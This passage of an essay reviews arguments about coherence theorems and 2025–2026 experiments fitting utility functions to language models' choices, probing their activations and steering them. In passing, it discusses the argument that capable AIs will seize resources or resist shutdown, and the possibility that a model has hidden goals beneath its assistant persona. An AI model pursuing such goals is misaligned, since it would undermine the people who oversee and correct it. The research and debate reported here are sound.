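The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He claimed that none of the cited theorems proves that an agent risks choosing an option that is worse by its own preferences unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

The VNM theorem starts from the axioms and does not involve losses. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it links avoiding dominated choices to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

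Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Suppose A is a Fabergé egg, A+ is the egg plus a dollar, and B is a lost wedding album. An agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B.

Such an agent can lose a dollar in two trades. It starts with A+, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it prefers A+ to the A it ends up with. Thornley responds that the agent can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

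| Choice | Agent's preference | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep A+ or take B | None | Either | Either |
| Having taken B, keep it or take A | None | Either | Keep B |

The rule does not force an agent that foresees its trades to take the worse of two options. Suppose the agent gave up X and now faces Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule forbids Y, so the agent must take Z. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X, and an agent that knew it would face only these two options would have kept X. The proof assumes that the agent knows which trades to expect, has transitive strict preferences, and remembers what it has turned down.

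The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four VNM axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume the fourth axiom, completeness. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without being vulnerable to money pumps, those three arguments do not apply to it.

Several replies were about the term "coherence theorem". Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses it for any theorem showing that an agent must look consistent in some way or suffer some penalty. One commenter thought a loose definition like this was perfectly good and that Thornley's title was misleading. Thornley answered that people could use the term as they liked, but that whatever they meant by it, the premise would either be false or fail to support the conclusion.

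Shah offered his own theorem about an agent that has a price, possibly negative, for switching from any situation to any other. If the agent can't be money-pumped, and it would pay to switch from A to B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to switch from C back to A. Otherwise a trader could profit by taking it through all three switches. Shah acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every switch assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and an agent without them may still not maximise expected utility.

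In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which assumes that value depends only on the final state, so two histories that end in the same state have the same value. This blocks Shah's construction, but it assumes the premise that Shah said was missing, that the agent cares about how things turn out.

I think Thornley is right about the cited theorems, and Shah did not dispute the mathematics. Whether capable AIs will have gaps in their preferences is still an open question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats such gaps as an opportunity and proposes tool-like AI systems whose preferences are coherent locally but do not add up to a single utility function.

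Whether a utility function fits the choices of Thornley's agent also depends on what the function assigns utilities to. Suppose that on Monday the agent swaps A+ for B and then refuses to swap B for A. A utility function over the three goods fits that day's choices if B has at least as much utility as A+. On Tuesday the agent starts afresh with B and swaps it for A, which requires A to have at least as much utility as B. No single function over the goods fits both days, because A would then need at least as much utility as A+, and A+ must have more utility than A. A function over histories would fit both days, but some function over histories fits any behaviour.

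### What it would take to predict behaviour

For a constructivist, an AI agent has a utility function if its preferences fit one. To predict what it will do, we also need to know which differences between outcomes it cares about, and that its preferences will stay the same. Suppose a purchasing agent has often paid up to $40 to save an hour and has always refused to pay more. If it cares only about time and money, and its preferences are stable, we can predict that it will refuse to pay $50 for a courier that saves an hour. We can't predict this if it might also care about something else, such as the colour of the courier's van.

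According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), eliminating a model's violations of a set of axioms makes its choices consistent but does not specify which utility function it should have. Predicting that an AI will seize resources or resist shutdown therefore requires a further premise about which outcomes it ranks highly.

For a realist, an agent has a utility function if something inside it registers how strongly it wants each outcome and helps to produce its choices. Coherence theorems cannot show this, because a large enough table of stored answers could make the same choices without any such internal state. The realist therefore needs evidence about the mechanism that produces the choices. The realist also needs a premise about how desires lead to choices, because an agent can have definite desires without maximising expected utility. Grace's argument also requires that the agent, its makers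 or its competitors can correct conflicts among its preferences.

Training on outcomes gives a constructivist some reason to expect that an AI's choices will keep favouring the outcomes that earned high grades. It gives a realist some reason to think that the AI wants those outcomes, but a system that had only learned which actions score well would have earned the same grades. If those actions stopped working, an AI that wanted the outcome would look for another way to reach it, while one that had only learned the actions might keep repeating them.

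## Have experiments found utility functions in language models?

Some programs plainly have utility functions in the realist sense. Suppose a delivery program stores the number 10 for a parcel that arrives on time, 6 for one that arrives late and 0 for one that gets lost. A fast route has a 70% chance of an on-time delivery and a 30% chance of losing the parcel, while a slow route always delivers it late. The program calculates an expected utility of 7 for the fast route and 6 for the slow one, so it takes the fast route. If a programmer changes the 6 to an 8, it takes the slow route instead. Anyone can read the stored numbers without watching the program choose, and changing them can change its choices.

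Nobody designed any part of a language model to serve as a utility function. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Developers usually train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This score, called the reward, comes from outside the network, and the network can learn to give high-scoring answers without representing the score. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the reward models that developers use in training with a language model's own values.

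If a language model has a utility function in the realist sense, it must have formed during training, and researchers have to look for it. Four groups published relevant experiments between February 2025 and June 2026, before the strongest models of December 2026 existed.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B". A model may change its answer when asked the same question again, or favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers repeated the questions in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

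They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies around an average from one choice to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies. The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into about 84% and 2 into about 98%. If a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2 instead, it should choose the parrot about 69% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched the recorded choices, then checked how well these predicted other choices.

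The predictions improved as models got larger. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes, while a model that answered at random would have them in a quarter.

The gap between two Thurstonian utilities depends on how consistently one option is chosen over the other, rather than on choices between lotteries, as with VNM utilities. Someone who always takes $101 over $100 has a large Thurstonian gap between the two sums, even if their choices between lotteries show that the extra dollar matters very little to them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested lotteries separately. They estimated a utility for each lottery from the models' choices and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and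 the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

A constructivist can conclude that the larger models' answers to this kind of question come close to fitting a utility function, though the variances allow for choices that a strict utility function would rule out. Mazeika and colleagues go further, claiming that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". A realist would need more evidence for this claim, because other numbers and other rules could describe the same choices.

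Forced choices also cannot show whether a model's preferences are complete, because a model with no preference still has to pick an option. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

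This does not prove that the ranking was an accident of the method. GPT-4o may have learned that people expect a neutral answer to such questions, and still favor one option when it can't answer neutrally. A constructivist has to decide which answers count as GPT-4o's preferences.

According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their preferences when the options included "Equal Preference" and "Depends". "Equal Preference" expresses indifference, which is compatible with completeness, but "Depends" might mean that the model has no preference until it learns more.

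### Small improvements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's choices still make sense when an outcome gets slightly better or worse. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each to form a seven-step ladder. A ladder might run from a nature reserve that exists only on paper to one with full legal protection. After checking the order of the steps, they kept 100 ladders.

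Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times. If a model prefers higher steps to lower ones, it should choose a higher step over a given outside statement at least as often as a lower one. They call a set of seven results strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next higher one. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but the set fails if the fifth is 45% instead of 65%.

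The table shows the percentage of sets that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

When standard GPT-5.4 had to choose between two steps on the same ladder, it picked the higher one about 99% of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders does not explain the models' failures. GPT-5.4 preferred the higher step in a direct comparison, but was sometimes less likely to choose it than the lower step when each was compared with something else.

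A single small dip in the win rate is enough to fail the strict monotonicity test. The average pass rate across all 16 model configurations was 59.5%, although the win rates mostly followed a rising curve. A model can also pass without responding to the improvements at all, by choosing the ladder statement every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its sets showed a statistically reliable trend. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining had a pass rate of 10.1%, but 87.4% of its sets showed a reliable trend. A high pass rate may therefore partly reflect flat win rates.

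These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes picked at random from a varied list will often be far apart in the model's ranking, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. A constructivist can say that a utility function describes the models' broad rankings well and their fine ones badly. A realist can attribute the dips to noise in a real quantity, but the dips could also occur if each question triggered a separate response and no such quantity existed.

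Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are not due to noise, because they cluster by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the sets about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. This inference seems too quick, since a Thurstonian model allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others.

### Working for a preferred outcome

A utility function that predicts answers to "A or B?" questions might not predict anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

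They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked highly and another for an outcome it ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without being told which outcome each was written for.

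| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility did not help, and on the essay task, neither did letting the models reason. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Exhorting the models did produce better work, which shows that they could do better and that the judges could recognise it.

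Realists hold that utilities help to cause preferences, but this does not by itself imply that utilities cause effort. A model might choose between outcomes by how much it wants them, yet write the same way whatever the prize. It might also doubt that the sponsor exists. The work got worse when the outcomes were harmful, which is some evidence against such doubt, but training against helping with harm could have caused this whatever the model believed about the sponsor.

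The result is harder to explain for a realist who thinks that these utilities measure desire in the ordinary sense, because someone who badly wants an outcome, and thinks that better work would bring it about, usually has some reason to work better. For a constructivist, the fitted function still summarises the choices between outcomes but does not extend to choices about how well to write.

Later work has tested models on choices that affect what they do next. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text required was the same. When choosing which questions to answer, more capable models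 had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. By contrast, Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence did not rise steadily with model size, and standard GPT-5.4 was less coherent than GPT-5.4 Mini. More capable models may be better at avoiding cycles among dissimilar options without being better at ranking similar ones.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a constructivist approach to medical decisions. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease, separately asked for a diagnosis, and calculated what relative weights on missed cases and false alarms would best explain the answers. For example, a model that diagnoses illness whenever it thinks the chance is above 20% acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 ×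 4 = 0.8 × 1. The models' decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with such weights. All the models had trouble stating the weights that explained their own decisions, but constructivism doesn't require an agent to know its utilities.

Some fitted utilities carry over to new situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicted with the good of the group or the environment. Preferences estimated from standard economic tests did not consistently predict how the models played. But a description fitted to play in one game helped predict play in the others. It combined utilities with short-sighted planning and random mistakes. For a constructivist, this is better evidence than a close fit to a single questionnaire, because the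 same preferences explain choices in different settings.

### Reading and changing the numbers inside

Realists need evidence about what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 3 and the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.2, the output is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. Researchers choose the weights so that the output predicts something of interest, then test the probe on new cases.

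Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utilities they had fitted. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) describes a similar result by Ren and colleagues, who asked models which of two conversations had made them happier. Their probes predicted 82.9% of the choices, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices.

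A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the model's choices, but the model may not use that information to choose. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, after fitting utilities to models' choices between pairs of tasks. Their probes' scores correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.867 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, changes in the probes' scores for tasks about cheese closely matched changes in the models' choices.

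They then used the probe's weights for steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. They added the pattern while Gemma processed one task and subtracted it while Gemma processed the other. As steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random pattern of the same size had no effect.

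For a realist, this is the most persuasive of the four studies, because the intervention resembles changing a number in the delivery program. But the resemblance is imperfect. Several unrelated patterns in the activations tracked Gemma's preferences, so the researchers do not claim to have found a unique one. Steering also shows only that a pattern *can* control a choice, not that it normally does. In Qwen, steering had no comparable effect, even though the probe made better predictions there.

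The experiment also let the models choose tasks directly, with no lotteries. It therefore gives some evidence for a quantity like strength of desire, but no evidence that Gemma weights this quantity by probability, as expected utility theory requires.

A constructivist can accept all these findings and still deny that the probe measures utility. If its output favoured one task while Gemma reliably chose the other, the constructivist would say the probe was wrong about Gemma's utilities. A realist could say that Gemma wanted the first task more but that something else determined its choice.

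### The model or the persona?

A chatbot's default persona, or character, is a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make the language model adopt another with very different preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the assistant's probe would work for other personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe had only predicted what the assistant would prefer, its predictions should have had a similar correlation with the evil persona's utilities. The correlation was instead 0.243, which is weak but suggests that the two personas share some of the mechanisms behind their preferences.

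Steering transferred more strongly. Across six other personas, steering with the assistant's pattern moved the average probability of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. But these personas were created by prompting Gemma. In Qwen, almost nothing transferred between the default assistant and a sadistic persona created by further training.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two accounts of what lies behind a persona. According to the persona selection model, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, so the goals we observe would be that character's. On the rival account, the underlying model is an agent that plays the assistant, perhaps with goals of its own. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same beneath every persona.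 This is some evidence against the rival account, though they tested only seven personas in this way.

A constructivist attributes utilities to anything with sufficiently consistent preferences. If Gemma prefers one task to another as the assistant but has the opposite preference as the evil persona, no single utility function over the tasks fits both sets of choices. The constructivist could assign each persona its own utility function, or assign the model one function over combinations of tasks and personas.

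A realist could say that Gemma might have one mechanism for comparing tasks, while the strength of each desire depends on the persona. A delivery program that serves several customers could work the same way, storing the value of a late parcel in one place in its memory but loading a different number for each customer. The sadistic version of Qwen would need a different explanation, perhaps that further training had created a separate mechanism.

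A persona's description is also an unreliable guide to its utilities. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 descriptions of what to care about, such as their own payoff or the environment, and inferred the models' preferences from how they played games. These preferences broadly matched the descriptions, but how closely they matched varied with the model, the game and what the persona was supposed to value.
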